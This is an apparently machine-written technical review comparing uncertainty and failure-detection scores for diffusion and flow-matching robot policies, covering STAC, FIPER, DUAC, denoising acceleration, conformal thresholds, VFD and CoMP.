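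Evidence from other kinds of data is mixed. On recordings of brain activity, *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) found that generative detectors did substantially better than classifier-based ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025) used a diffusion model of proteins bound to small molecules. Unfamiliar protein families generally received lower log-likelihoods, but one scored higher than the training data. For medical images, *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) notes that exact diffusion likelihoods share the limitations of other likelihood-based detectors. None of these studies used robot actions. The problems of scale, coordinates and typicality follow from what a density is, so they don't depend on such evidence.

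### A policy that scores its own action

The most serious limitation appears when the monitor scores the chunk that the policy has just drawn. One can split its log-density into two parts:

log p(a|o) = −H(o) + r

H(o) is the entropy of the policy's actions for this observation, and r is a random remainder that averages zero. Suppose the monitor ranks the chunk by log-density against 99 others that the policy draws for the same observation. Every rank is equally likely, whether the robot faces a familiar mug or an unfamiliar vessel, and whether the policy is good or bad. The correction that removed the effect of scale also removes all information about the scene, and an alarm for the lowest rank would go off in exactly one percent of decisions.

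Without the correction, the score contains H(o), which measures how concentrated the actions are but not whether they are concentrated in the right place. A policy that aims 3 cm too far right, with the usual half-centimetre scatter, has the same entropy (0.73 nats) as one that aims correctly.

Classifiers have a similar weakness. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, note that a network trained to distinguish cats from dogs may confidently classify an aeroplane as one of them, because its uncertainty concerns which label to choose, not whether the image belongs to either class. They also trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped so much with those for cats that a detector based on them reached an AUROC of only 0.537. If a policy's image encoder likewise gives the unfamiliar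 vessel the same features as a mug, p(a|o) will be identical for both, so no score computed from it can distinguish them.

Even if the encoder keeps the two apart, a single trained network represents only one of the many policies that would fit the demonstrations. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) gives this as a reason why the likelihoods of generative models are unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. Measuring epistemic uncertainty requires several networks, like the copies trained for the vessel example. For M networks with action densities p₁ to p_M, the decomposition that Römer and colleagues use for generalist policies gives

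I = H[ (1/M) Σᵢ pᵢ(a|o) ] − (1/M) Σᵢ H[ pᵢ(a|o) ]

This difference is the mutual information between the action and the choice of network, which is how much one learns about which network produced the action by seeing it. Suppose two networks again choose opposite grasps, now with σ = 0.01 for all 70 values. Each network's distribution has an entropy of −223.0 nats (the entropy of a density can be negative) and the pooled distribution has an entropy of −222.3 nats, so the mutual information is still log 2. One can therefore tell from an action, with near certainty, which network produced it.

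For comparison, free movement with σ = 0.1 has an entropy of −62 nats. The entropy of either network, or of the pool, is about 160 nats lower, which would suggest more certainty even though the two networks contradict each other completely. Only subtracting the average entropy from the total reveals the conflict. The subtraction also cancels the effects of scale and coordinates, which change both entropies by the same amount.

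The mutual information can't exceed log M, so it doesn't show how far apart the proposed actions are. It is also zero if all networks make the same mistake. Computing the mutual information requires the action densities of several networks, so an exact likelihood from one policy isn't enough.

### What the likelihood is still good for

A monitor can still use the entropy to detect when a policy becomes unusually vague. If the standard deviation of all 70 values is 50% larger than in the same phase of earlier attempts, the entropy is 28 nats higher, almost five times the random variation in the log-density of a single chunk. Vagueness doesn't always lead to failure, because varied or clumsy demonstrations can also cause it. FIPER therefore raises an alarm only if the observations are also unfamiliar.

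The likelihood is more informative about actions that the policy did not draw, such as the rest of an old plan or a command from a human operator. These aren't random samples from p(a|o), so a monitor can learn something from how their likelihood ranks among the policy's own samples. Suppose the old plan was to grasp the mug from the right, at 5 cm, and the policy now chooses the left in 90 percent of cases. The log-density of the old plan is −2.5 nats, and about 13 percent of the policy's own commands score lower. The monitor can let the robot continue with this less common but valid plan. If the policy instead chooses only the left, the log-density falls to −200 nats and the monitor should stop the robot.

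A monitor could also compare p(a|o) with p(a), the density from a second model trained on the same actions without the observations. The ratio measures how much more likely an action is in this scene than across all scenes, and it doesn't depend on the coordinates. It still tends to be larger in precise phases, so the monitor would need to compare it with the ratios of the policy's own samples. Zhang (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argues that likelihood ratios are the principled way to detect unfamiliar data, and that there was no reason to expect the density alone to be lower for such data.

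A low likelihood for an action the policy did not generate shows only that the policy was unlikely to produce it. For example, if an operator corrects the robot's grasp on the unfamiliar vessel, the policy may assign the correct movement almost no probability.

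## Scores from sampled actions and from the shape of the denoising path

Several working monitors estimate how spread out a diffusion policy's actions are from quantities the policy produces easily, without evaluating the likelihood p(a|o). Some draw a batch of action chunks for the same observation and measure how much the chunks differ. Others generate one chunk and examine the velocities the network computed while generating it.

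### Comparing one plan with the next

Agia and colleagues built a monitor called Sentinel. One of its two parts, STAC (statistical temporal action consistency), checks for erratic behaviour. Suppose a policy plans a chunk of 16 actions and executes eight before replanning. The last eight actions of the old chunk then cover the same timesteps as the first eight of the new one. STAC samples a batch of chunks at each decision and measures the distance between the old and new action distributions over these shared timesteps. If nothing unexpected happens in the scene, the two distributions should agree.

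Drawing samples avoids two integrals. The first is over the denoising steps and makes the likelihood hard to compute. The second is over the actions outside the overlap, and it is needed because the density of a whole chunk doesn't directly give the density of eight of its actions. A program with an exact likelihood would still need the second integral, but one with samples can ignore the actions outside the overlap.

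One of the distances is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). With a and a′ from the old batch and b and b′ from the new one, it is

MMD = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 · average k(a, b)

where k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/β) is near 1 for similar plans and near 0 for very different ones. In the mug example, let k be 1 for two plans that grasp from the same side and 0 otherwise. If both batches divide evenly between left and right, the MMD is ½ + ½ − 1 = 0, so the existence of two valid grasps doesn't raise the score. If all the old plans go right and all the new ones go left, it is 2.

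The score also rises when the policy settles on one of several options. Suppose the old batch was evenly divided between left and right, but the arm has since moved to the right and all the new plans go right. The MMD is then ½ + 1 − 1 = ½, a quarter of its value for a complete reversal. Römer and colleagues raise this objection in their paper on FIPER, noting that STAC typically gives high uncertainty in such cases.

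Agia and colleagues also tested the KL divergence in both directions. They estimate a density from each batch by placing a small Gaussian bump on every sample, which gives a rough likelihood for the shared actions. The two directions give very different values when the policy settles on one option. With the exact densities of the mug example, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats, when averaged over the new plans. It is about 99 nats when averaged over the old plans, because half of them lie where the new distribution has almost no density. The Gaussian bumps smooth the densities, which makes the second figure smaller.

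Agia and colleagues sampled 256 chunks per decision for Push-T and for pushing a real chair under a table, where the policy has more distinct ways to act, and 32 for two simulated tasks with less variety. They omit the binary commands that open and close the gripper. STAC also needs consecutive chunks to overlap, so it has nothing to compare if the robot executes every chunk to the end, as SmolVLA's real robots did. STAC detected only 6 percent of the failures when Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested it on a policy that executes whole chunks, in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*.

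A policy that makes the same mistake at every decision also produces small distances. In one simulated task, two robots must cover an object with a cloth, and the policy tends to let go of the cloth before reaching the object, even though each new plan agrees with the previous one. In tests dominated by such failures, STAC detected 44 percent of them. Agia and colleagues therefore combine it with a vision-language model, which they use to classify from video whether the robot is making progress.

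### Entropy, one timestep at a time

FIPER's action-chunk entropy needs only the current batch. Römer and colleagues convert each sampled chunk into a series of gripper positions in three-dimensional space. For each future timestep, the program divides that space into cells and counts how many samples fall into each. The length of a cell along each axis is a fixed fraction of the range of movement in successful attempts. If a fraction p_c of the samples falls into cell c, the entropy for timestep i is

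E_i = −Σ_c p_c log₂ p_c

and the score is the sum of E_i over all the timesteps in the chunk.

In the mug example, if cells are 2 cm wide and the samples for each grasp all land in a cell of their own, the entropy at a single timestep is 1 bit, however far apart the grasps are. The policy from the previous section that spreads its commands evenly over 17.4 cm has the same variance as the two grasps, but it fills nine cells and scores about 3.2 bits. The score also depends somewhat on the size and position of the cells. If a cell border runs through the middle of one grasp, the two grasps score 1.5 bits instead of 1.

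Römer and colleagues chose the coordinates by hand, using gripper positions. They argue that uncertainty about where the gripper will go is relevant to the task, whereas uncertainty about joint velocities may not be. They tried including the gripper's orientation and saw no improvement.

The timesteps are treated separately because a joint histogram would need far too many samples. With ten cells along each of three axes, one timestep has 1,000 cells, but 16 timesteps together have 10⁴⁸. Even if the samples at each timestep fell into just two cells, independently of the other timesteps, there would be 65,536 possible combinations, so almost every chunk in a batch of 256 would have its own. The estimated entropy would then be close to 8 bits, the maximum for 256 samples, and would hardly change if the actions became more spread out.

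The sum leaves out the connection between timesteps. Suppose the grasps are already apart at all 16 timesteps and every sampled plan stays on one side of the mug. The only uncertainty is which side, so the true entropy is 1 bit, but the program counts that bit once per timestep and reports 16 bits. A policy that picked a side at random for every action would also score 16 bits, correctly. The score therefore can't distinguish a policy that chooses between two smooth plans from one that jitters between sides, although avoiding this jitter is a main reason for generating actions in chunks. The score is also higher the earlier the plans separate, because every timestep after the separation adds another bit.

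Adaptive Action Chunking (AAC) uses a similar score to decide how many actions the robot should execute before replanning. As Ben-Ami and colleagues describe it, AAC draws 20 chunks and estimates the entropy of each future action from the covariance of the samples. It then averages the entropy over the first action, the first two, the first three and so on. The robot replans just before the action where this average rises most sharply, subject to a minimum number of actions. For example, if the first three actions each have an entropy of 1 and the fourth has an entropy of 5, the average jumps from 1 to 2 at the fourth action, so the robot executes three. Because this entropy comes from the covariance, it has the same weakness as variance when several actions are valid.

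### How much is still undecided at one point on the path

The spread of the actions also leaves a trace in the velocity field. Suppose a flow-matching policy has reached the partly denoised chunk x at flow time s. In training, x would have come from a blend (1 − s)·z + s·a, and many different finished chunks a could have contributed to the same x. If a is known, x has a Gaussian distribution around s·a with a standard deviation of 1 − s. Each candidate a therefore receives a weight proportional to

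p(a|o) · N(x; s·a, (1 − s)² I)

Let m(x) be the weighted average of the candidates and Cov(a|x, o) their covariance. The covariance describes how uncertain the final action still is, and we can relate it to the Jacobian J of the velocity field in two steps.

The first step uses the fact that the ideal velocity is the average of a − z. Since z = (x − s·a)/(1 − s), the difference a − z equals (a − x)/(1 − s), and taking the average over the candidates gives

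v(x, s, o) = (m(x) − x)/(1 − s)

The velocity thus points from x towards the average candidate. Solving for m(x) and differentiating gives ∂m/∂x = I + (1 − s)·J.

For the second step, move x by a tiny vector δ. The Gaussian factor for a candidate a changes in proportion to exp(s·a·δ/(1 − s)²), so candidates that lie in the direction of δ gain weight. The average moves by s/(1 − s)² · Cov(a|x, o) · δ, which is larger if the candidates are more spread out. This is a second expression for ∂m/∂x, and setting the two equal gives

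Cov(a|x, o) = ((1 − s)²/s) · (I + (1 − s)·J)

The sum of the diagonal entries is the total remaining variance:

U = ((1 − s)²/s) · (D + (1 − s)·div v)

Lv, Xing and colleagues (2026) derive this identity for flow matching in *Uncertainty in a Single Pass*, and credit Manor and Michaeli (2024) with the corresponding result for diffusion models. Ben-Ami and colleagues cite the paper under an earlier title, *Divergence is uncertainty*, by Xing, Wang and Wang. *Training-Free Refinement of Flow Matching with Divergence-based Sampling* (2026) gives a closely related result, that the divergence at a point measures how much the training velocities there differ.

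In the ten-step run from z = 0.3, with grasps at exactly −5 and 5 cm, the remaining variance is 24.3 square centimetres at s = 0.1 and 19.3 at s = 0.2. It falls to 2.6 at s = 0.3 and is nearly zero from s = 0.4 onward, when the path has settled on the right-hand grasp.

The identity contains the same divergence as the likelihood formula, but it gives a variance instead of a likelihood. It uses the divergence at only one point and one flow time, whereas computing the likelihood requires the divergence at every flow time from 0 to 1 and the density of the starting noise. Suppose the grasps have their usual scatter of half a centimetre and a path is close to the right-hand grasp at s = 0.9. The remaining variance is 0.012 whether or not other demonstrators grasped from the left, but the density at the right-hand grasp is half as large if they did.

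Unlike the length of the starting noise, this score gives some warning of the path that starts at z = 0 and drives the gripper into the centre of the mug. The path is still exactly between the two grasps at s = 0.9, where the remaining variance is 0.067, almost six times the ordinary value.

The identity is exact only for an ideal velocity field. Lv and colleagues note that the Jacobian of a trained network need not be symmetric and can produce negative variances at small s, which they replace with zero. Early flow times are difficult because the network's errors are multiplied by (1 − s)²/s, which is 98 at s = 0.01 and 0.011 at s = 0.9. Lv and colleagues ran their tests on small photographs and brain scans, so the results don't show how well the identity works for robot actions.

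### DUAC: the identity in a robot policy

Ben-Ami and colleagues apply the identity to robot policies in DUAC (Divergence-based Uncertainty-aware Adaptive Action Chunking). The policy generates one chunk as usual, and DUAC examines the velocity field at s = 0.9 during generation. To score each future action separately, it estimates the sum of the diagonal entries of J that belong to that action, using Hutchinson's method with 40 random probes. The robot then uses AAC's rule to decide when to replan, with these scores in place of the entropies.

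DUAC and AAC respond differently to a choice between valid plans. The overall variance of the actions is the average remaining variance plus the variance of the average candidate m(x) across paths. DUAC measures the average remaining variance, while AAC estimates entropy from the overall covariance, which includes both parts. For the mug with two grasps, the overall variance is 25.25 square centimetres. At s = 0.9, the average remaining variance is only 0.012 square centimetres, and almost all the rest comes from the distance between the grasps.

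A late flow time also hides information that might be useful to a monitor. The table gives the remaining variance, in square centimetres, for four versions of the mug example, all with starting noise that has a standard deviation of 1 cm.

| Distribution of the policy's actions | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One grasp, scatter 0.1 cm | 0.010 | 0.0055 |
| One grasp, scatter 0.5 cm | 0.200 | 0.0118 |
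| Two grasps, scatter 0.5 cm, path settled on one | 0.200 | 0.0118 |
| Even spread over 17.4 cm | 1.000 | 0.0123 |

At s = 0.9, the position of x determines the final action to within about 0.11 cm, so the score is nearly the same for a half-centimetre scatter as for a blur over the whole range. At s = 0.5, the blur scores five times as high as a clean grasp, and a choice between two distant grasps still adds nothing to the score. An intermediate flow time may therefore suit a failure monitor better than the late one that Ben-Ami and colleagues chose for replanning.

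The value s = 0.9 was chosen partly because the scores agreed best with AAC's entropy there. The correlation was 0.88 for whole chunks over the course of a task and 0.80 for the profile of scores within a chunk. This close agreement suggests that the actions in the tests were mostly concentrated enough for differences to show up in the late score.

The main advantage of DUAC is speed. On an Nvidia A100 graphics card, a π0.5 policy needed 68 milliseconds to generate a chunk without a score, 204 with DUAC and 583 with AAC's 20 samples. On LIBERO-Pro, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with displaced objects, the policy succeeded in 47.2 percent of attempts when it always executed ten actions, 48.7 percent with AAC and 49.2 percent with DUAC. The half-point difference between the two adaptive methods is too small to show that one signal is more informative than the other.

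The methods differ more clearly when a task allows several approaches. On the task with two moka pots, where AAC's entropy is unusually high, each method succeeded in 75 of 100 attempts. The robot replanned 58 times per attempt with AAC and 49 times with DUAC, whose score rose only modestly. On RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, DUAC succeeded in 52.3 percent of attempts and AAC in 47.1, while executing a fixed 25 actions gave 51.8. Among four door tasks, the gap was largest for opening a double door, where DUAC succeeded 62 percent of the time and AAC 36. Ben-Ami and colleagues think that AAC replans too often there because the samples show different valid strategies. The door results fit this explanation, but other differences between the scores could also have contributed.

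### Paths that bend

Rao and colleagues avoid the Jacobian altogether. If a policy is certain of one exact action, every candidate is the same, so m(x) never changes. The path then runs straight from the noise to that action at constant velocity. To see what happens otherwise, one can differentiate v = (m − x)/(1 − s) along the path. The terms from the movement of x cancel, which leaves

dv/ds = (dm/ds)/(1 − s)

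The velocity therefore changes only if the average candidate changes while the policy is removing noise. Rao and colleagues call their score denoising acceleration. For the velocities v₀, v₁, … of the first p Euler steps, it is

accel = p · (‖v₁ − v₀‖ + … + ‖v_(p−1) − v_(p−2)‖) / (‖v₀‖ + … + ‖v_(p−1)‖)

The numerator adds up changes in direction and speed, and the denominator makes the score independent of overall speed. Generating a chunk already produces all these velocities, so the score requires no extra network evaluations.

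With ten steps from z = 0.3, the score is zero for a single grasp at exactly 5 cm, 0.08 if that grasp scatters by half a centimetre, and 1.40 for two exact grasps at −5 and 5 cm. Unlike DUAC at s = 0.9, the score reacts strongly to a harmless choice, because it includes the early part of the path, where the policy makes that choice. Rao and colleagues also observed this in π0.5, whose paths often bent when the policy had to decide whether to close a gripper that was about to touch a mug.

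Dividing by the speed makes the score depend on the grasp's position as well as its scatter. If the single grasp were at 0.5 cm instead of 5 cm, with the same scatter, the path would be much shorter and the score would be 1.13 instead of 0.08. The effect is probably much weaker in a chunk with 70 values, where the random starting noise contributes a large part of the path's length in every scene.

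The proof that the score tracks uncertainty covers a narrow case. Rao and colleagues assume an ideal velocity field and a distribution whose overall width σ shrinks while its shape stays the same. For small enough σ, the expected score is κσ² plus much smaller terms, where κ is a positive constant, so a wider distribution has a higher expected score. They state that this is a local result about averages and doesn't guarantee that the score ranks arbitrary distributions or single paths correctly.

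The proof also requires s to stay away from 1. For a single Gaussian grasp and a path with infinitely many steps, the total change in velocity between s = 0 and s = 1 is (1 + σ)·|z|. Raising σ from 0.01 to 0.5 increases this total by only about half, because the velocity on the path to a precise grasp changes sharply at the end. A score that covers the whole path can therefore be almost as high for a precise action as for a vague one.

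To test the score in practice, Rao and colleagues sampled several chunks for the same observation, measured how far apart they were, and calculated the rank correlation between this spread and the acceleration of a single path. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures rank the decisions identically. They did this for four robot policies on up to three benchmarks and for a small toy network. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the correlation using the full path, and the second is the correlation using however many initial steps gave the best result.

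| Policy | D3IL | LIBERO | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.54 / 0.79 | 0.38 / 0.68 |
| SmolVLA | 0.73 / 0.83 | 0.52 / 0.64 | 0.64 / 0.82 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.62 / 0.64 | 0.66 / 0.66 | 0.57 / 0.59 |
| VLA-JEPA | not tested | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.55 / 0.59 |
| Toy network | 0.68 / 0.73 | not tested | not tested |

D3IL is a simple obstacle-avoidance task, and LIBERO is the tabletop benchmark on which LIBERO-Pro builds. All the correlations are positive, but 0.38 for π0.5 in the kitchen tasks is weak. Leaving out the end of the path helped in ten of the twelve combinations, which is consistent with the problem near s = 1. The second figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked the best number of steps after computing the correlation for each one. With π0.5 on LIBERO, the best point was about 40 percent of the way along the path, whether the policy took 4 steps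 or 20.

### Confident mistakes and unfamiliar scenes

Because the acceleration correlates strongly with sampled dispersion, it can replace sampling with less computation, but it also has sampling's main weakness. For the vessel that appears in no demonstration, one trained copy of the policy may always choose the right-hand grasp, with a scatter of half a centimetre. Its action-chunk entropy is then zero if the samples for each timestep fit into one cell, its remaining variance at s = 0.9 is 0.012, and its acceleration is about 0.08. STAC detects no change between decisions. The policy would get the same scores on a familiar mug with one grasp, even if its grasp fails on the vessel.

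Agia and colleagues tested the variance of sampled actions as a simple alternative to STAC, and note that it doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty either. Rao and colleagues describe a robot that was supposed to turn off one stove burner but misread the instruction and turned on another. Their acceleration score stayed low, and they expect that sampling the action again would not have helped, because the mistake arose in the part of the model that interprets the instruction. The score also missed failures at tasks such as pressing a small microwave button, where a tiny error is enough to fail.

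These scores can nevertheless work on unfamiliar scenes, because a network often produces an irregular velocity field when it has to extrapolate. Ben-Ami and colleagues moved the objects in ten simulated tasks further and further from their usual positions. DUAC's average score rose with each increase in displacement at every flow time they tested, while the success rate fell from 99.6 to 10.2 percent. The score rose most at s = 0.5, the earliest flow time. They suggest this is because x contains less information about the final action at that point, so the velocity depends more on the observation. They tested only one type of change and reported averages, which don't show how reliably the score would identify a single failing attempt.

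Römer and colleagues compared failures in familiar conditions with successes in unfamiliar ones and found that action-chunk entropy was clearly higher on average for the failures, so it didn't depend only on novelty. But the gap between failures and successes was generally smaller for scores computed from actions than for scores computed from observations.

Rao and colleagues found sharply curved paths and widely scattered actions when π0.5 faced situations outside its training data, often after unexpected collisions. In one failed attempt, the acceleration rose sharply after a pitcher slipped out of the gripper. The score detected the consequences of the mistake, so it could be used to stop the robot but came too late to prevent the slip.

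In a more controlled comparison, their toy network learned two-dimensional actions for six observations, three with a single cluster of correct actions and three with two clusters. The researchers then gave it three observations it had never seen. In the most extreme example they show of each type, the standard deviation of the generated actions was 0.08 for the observation with one cluster, 0.44 for the unfamiliar observation and 0.75 for the familiar observation with two clusters. The unfamiliar observation increased the spread, but less than having two clusters of correct actions did.

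## From a score to an alarm: thresholds, accuracy and delay

A monitor also needs a threshold for whichever score it computes. Developers usually set one by conformal calibration, which requires no examples of failure. The robot performs the task under ordinary conditions until it has succeeded, say, 20 times, and the program records the highest score during each success. The program then picks a threshold from these 20 numbers and raises an alarm as soon as the score in a later attempt exceeds that threshold.

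The program uses one number per attempt because the monitor makes many decisions during each one. If each of 50 decisions had an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the monitor would interrupt 92 percent of successful attempts.

### What 20 successful attempts can guarantee

Suppose the robot succeeds a 21st time under the same conditions. Its highest score is equally likely to take any rank among the 21, so it exceeds the other 20 with a probability of 1/21, or 4.8 percent. For a false-alarm target of 5 percent, the program can therefore set the threshold at the largest score it has seen. In general, with n successful attempts and a permitted false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest of the recorded maxima, where

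k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

For n = 20 and α = 0.05, k is 20. For n = 10, k is 11, but there are only ten scores, so no finite threshold guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent. Using the largest of the ten scores as the threshold guarantees only a rate of at most 1/11, or 9.1 percent. A 5 percent target requires at least 19 successful attempts, and a 1 percent target requires at least 99.

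The guaranteed false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets that the developer might have collected, so the rate for a particular set can be higher. If all 20 successes in a set happen to have low scores, the threshold will be too low. About one in eight sets of 20 successes leads to an actual false-alarm rate above 10 percent.

The guarantee limits false alarms on successful attempts comparable to those used for calibration, but it doesn't limit missed failures. A monitor that drew its scores at random would also satisfy it, and would catch only about 5 percent of failures. If the lighting, the objects or the policy change, the guarantee no longer applies. Xu and colleagues saw this on real robots when they calibrated FAIL-Detect under the original conditions and then tested it under changed ones, such as a crumpled towel or a towel of a new colour. With most scores, the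 monitor raised more false alarms, and at times it flagged nearly every successful attempt.

### Thresholds that change during the task

A constant threshold has to be high enough for the phase in which scores are normally highest. Suppose that in successful attempts the score averages 2 while the arm approaches the mug and 10 while the gripper closes. A constant threshold might then be 13, and a score of 8 during the approach would not raise an alarm, although it is four times the usual value for that phase.

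FAIL-Detect uses a threshold that varies with time. It splits the successful attempts into two groups and uses the first to calculate the average score at each timestep and, in one version, the typical deviation from that average. For each attempt in the second group, it finds the largest rise above the average, measured in typical deviations, and ranks these values as before. Suppose the average score is 2 during the approach and 10 during the grasp, with typical deviations of 1 and 2. If the ranking gives 1.5, each threshold is 1.5 typical deviations above the average, or 3.5 during the approach and 13 during the grasp. A score of 8 during the approach now triggers an alarm.

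Each attempt in the second group still contributes a single number, so the guarantee holds. But for a target of 5 percent, that group alone must contain at least 19 attempts. In simulation, Xu and colleagues had more than 500 for each flow-matching policy. For the real robot that wipes up a spill, they had 12 to 18, so the lowest target they could guarantee was between 5.3 and 7.7 percent.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER with a similar band, a constant threshold, and a simpler rule that takes a separate quantile of the scores at each timestep. The simpler rule has no guarantee for the whole attempt because the small risks at each timestep add up. The table shows FIPER's results with each threshold, averaged over five tasks and ten target rates from 1 to 10 percent. The last column gives the average time of a correct alarm as a share of the longest permitted attempt.

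| Threshold | Failures flagged | Successes not flagged | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate quantile at each timestep | 91% | 65% | 0.30 |
| Time-varying band | 72% | 84% | 0.47 |
| Constant | 59% | 87% | 0.45 |

The target false-alarm rates average 5.5 percent, but even the two thresholds that come with a guarantee flagged 13 and 16 percent of the successful attempts. Many of the test attempts took place under changed conditions, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The researchers also used the same successful attempts to train part of the monitor and to calibrate it. They acknowledge that the proof requires separate data, because a network's scores tend to be lower on attempts it has already seen.

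### FAIL-Detect: scores learned from successes

The studies mostly report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes left unflagged. A monitor that always raises an alarm, never raises one, or raises them at random gets 0.5.

Xu and colleagues tested nine scores on four simulated tasks, such as placing a square nut on a rod, and on two real tasks, folding a towel and wiping up a spill. In simulation, they raised the camera by 10 centimetres partway through some attempts. On the real robots, they changed the towels, and in some attempts a person pulled the towel after the first fold. With the best learned or newly adapted score for each setting, balanced accuracy averages about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on real robots. These figures are optimistic, because a developer would have to choose a score before knowing the results.

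Across 16 comparisons with flow-matching policies in simulation, logpZO, which maps an observation back towards noise, scored in the top three 11 times, random network distillation 10 times, and STAC, which compares successive plans, 9 times. Half of these comparisons used weighted accuracy, in which the policy's success rate is the weight on the share of failures flagged. On the nut task, where the policy succeeded in 90 percent of attempts, a monitor that flagged everything would score 0.90. The measure therefore favours sensitive monitors when the policy usually succeeds, so a ranking based on it may not suit a robot whose owner wants few interruptions.

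STAC's alarms came very late. As in Sentinel, the monitor it is part of, STAC adds up its scores from the start of the attempt and compares the total with a constant threshold. On the nut task, its average detection time was step 352, while a successful attempt took about 151 steps. The time-varying threshold reduced the detection time to step 119 and raised STAC's weighted accuracy from 0.38 to 0.76. On a task with a drinks can, however, the time-varying threshold lowered weighted accuracy. FIPER also found that cumulative scores depend strongly on duration. A failed attempt often continues until time runs out, so its total keeps growing even if no single score is unusual.

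### FIPER: unfamiliar observations and vague actions

FIPER raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the action-chunk entropy, which measures how blurred the sampled plans are, is high. It measures unfamiliarity by random network distillation, which trains one network to reproduce the outputs of another whose weights are random and fixed. Both networks receive the features that the policy's encoder extracts from the observation, and the training uses only observations from successful attempts. The first network isn't trained to match the second on other observations, so the difference between their outputs, which serves as the unfamiliarity score, usually grows on unfamiliar ones. This requires neither a density nor examples of failure, but it doesn't measure whether the policy can cope with an unfamiliar observation.

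The second condition addresses that problem. If the mug stands on an unfamiliar tablecloth and each sampled plan clearly grasps it from the left or the right, only the novelty score is high and the robot continues. FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent decisions, so a single strange camera image is less likely to stop the robot.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, which were folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. They trained and calibrated the monitors on 50 successful attempts per simulated task and 10 per real task. To cause failures, they changed the size, shape or position of the objects. FIPER's balanced accuracy was 0.78, compared with 0.74 for action-chunk entropy alone, 0.69 for logpZO, 0.68 for STAC and 0.67 for the novelty score alone.

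FIPER was more accurate than every older method on the two real tasks, but on each simulated task at least one older method matched or slightly outperformed it. The researchers chose each method's window length and threshold type by its results on these same tasks, so all the figures are probably somewhat higher than they would be on a new task.

### VFD: fewer false alarms in unfamiliar scenes

Velocity-field disagreement (VFD) compares the velocities that separately trained copies of a policy compute for the same partly denoised chunks. In their study of generalist policies, Römer and colleagues tested it with two copies on three sets of tasks:

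- Push-T without any changes, using a weak policy that succeeded in only 20 percent of attempts.
- LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that alters the camera position, lighting, background, object layout, the robot's starting position or the sensor noise. The 1,800 attempts used SmolVLA policies.
- Three tasks with a real arm and unfamiliar objects in the background, with 152 attempts in total.

VFD reached an average balanced accuracy of 72 percent, 8 percentage points higher than logpZO, the best of the older scores. It did better because it raised fewer false alarms. VFD flagged 19 percent of the successful attempts, compared with 42 percent for logpZO and 46 percent for random network distillation. On LIBERO-Plus, the two observation-based scores flagged 99 percent of the failures but also more than 60 percent of the successes.

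Judging from the averages, VFD caught about 63 percent of failures and logpZO about 70 percent. On the real-world task of placing a toy brick in a drawer and closing the drawer, VFD caught only 30 percent of failures, and logpZO had the higher balanced accuracy, 0.71 to 0.60. VFD's alarms also came later, so its average lead over logpZO shrinks from 8 points to about 1 on a measure that gives less credit for late alarms.

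### CoMP: one trained policy or two

Coherent moment propagation (CoMP) needs only one trained policy. It estimates how uncertainty about the weights in the policy's last layer spreads through the denoising steps. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues tested it with π0.5 on nine tasks from LIBERO-90, a collection of simulated household tasks. They chose tasks where the policy succeeded 30 to 70 percent of the time, and calibrated each threshold on 20 successful attempts.

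The better of two CoMP versions had a balanced accuracy of 0.794, while the best competing score reached 0.770. CoMP used image and language features that the competing score did not use in that test. Without them, CoMP's accuracy was 0.783, so they account for part of its lead.

The researchers then tested three tasks from robomimic, another set of simulated manipulation tasks, with the gripper or object displaced at the start. CoMP reached an accuracy of 0.773. Measuring disagreement between two independently trained policies gave higher accuracy, 0.831 with VFD and 0.825 with another disagreement score, DECU. When the researchers instead computed VFD from random variations of one policy's last layer, its accuracy was 0.772, about the same as CoMP's. On these tasks, training a second policy helped more than switching between the better scores. However, it also takes far more computation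 and storage. The researchers did not test trained ensembles on LIBERO-90.

### Why the rankings change from study to study

The table compares the average balanced accuracy of the same scores in the FIPER and VFD studies, which come from overlapping groups of researchers.

| Score | FIPER study | VFD study |
|---|---|---|
| Action-chunk entropy | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| logpZO | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| STAC | 0.68 | 0.56 |
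| Random network distillation on observations | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Both FIPER conditions | 0.78 | not tested |
| VFD | not tested | 0.72 |

Action-chunk entropy was better than logpZO in one study and worse in the other, partly because the tasks differed. Both studies include Push-T, but the FIPER study changed the shape and size of the block, while the VFD study left the scene unchanged and used a policy trained on only 50 demonstrations. On Push-T, action-chunk entropy and STAC both reached 0.71 in the FIPER study and 0.55 in the VFD study. A policy that fails most of the time in familiar scenes may behave much the same whether it succeeds or fails, which would make successes and failures hard to tell apart by their scores.

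The studies also trained logpZO and random network distillation on different data. The FIPER study used successful attempts by the policy, while the VFD study used the human demonstrations on which the policies were trained. A robot moves somewhat differently from the people it imitates, so a monitor trained on demonstrations might score the robot's ordinary successes as more unusual.

The most important difference may be how often the test includes unfamiliar scenes that the policy handles well. If the arm grasps the mug correctly on a new tablecloth, an alarm counts as false under balanced accuracy, even though the observation-based score correctly detected the new tablecloth. LIBERO-Plus contains many such cases. Xu and colleagues question whether all of them should count as successes, since robots that succeeded under changed conditions were often slow or jerky. A hospital might want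 an alarm when the robot moves this way, but a warehouse would probably want it to keep working.

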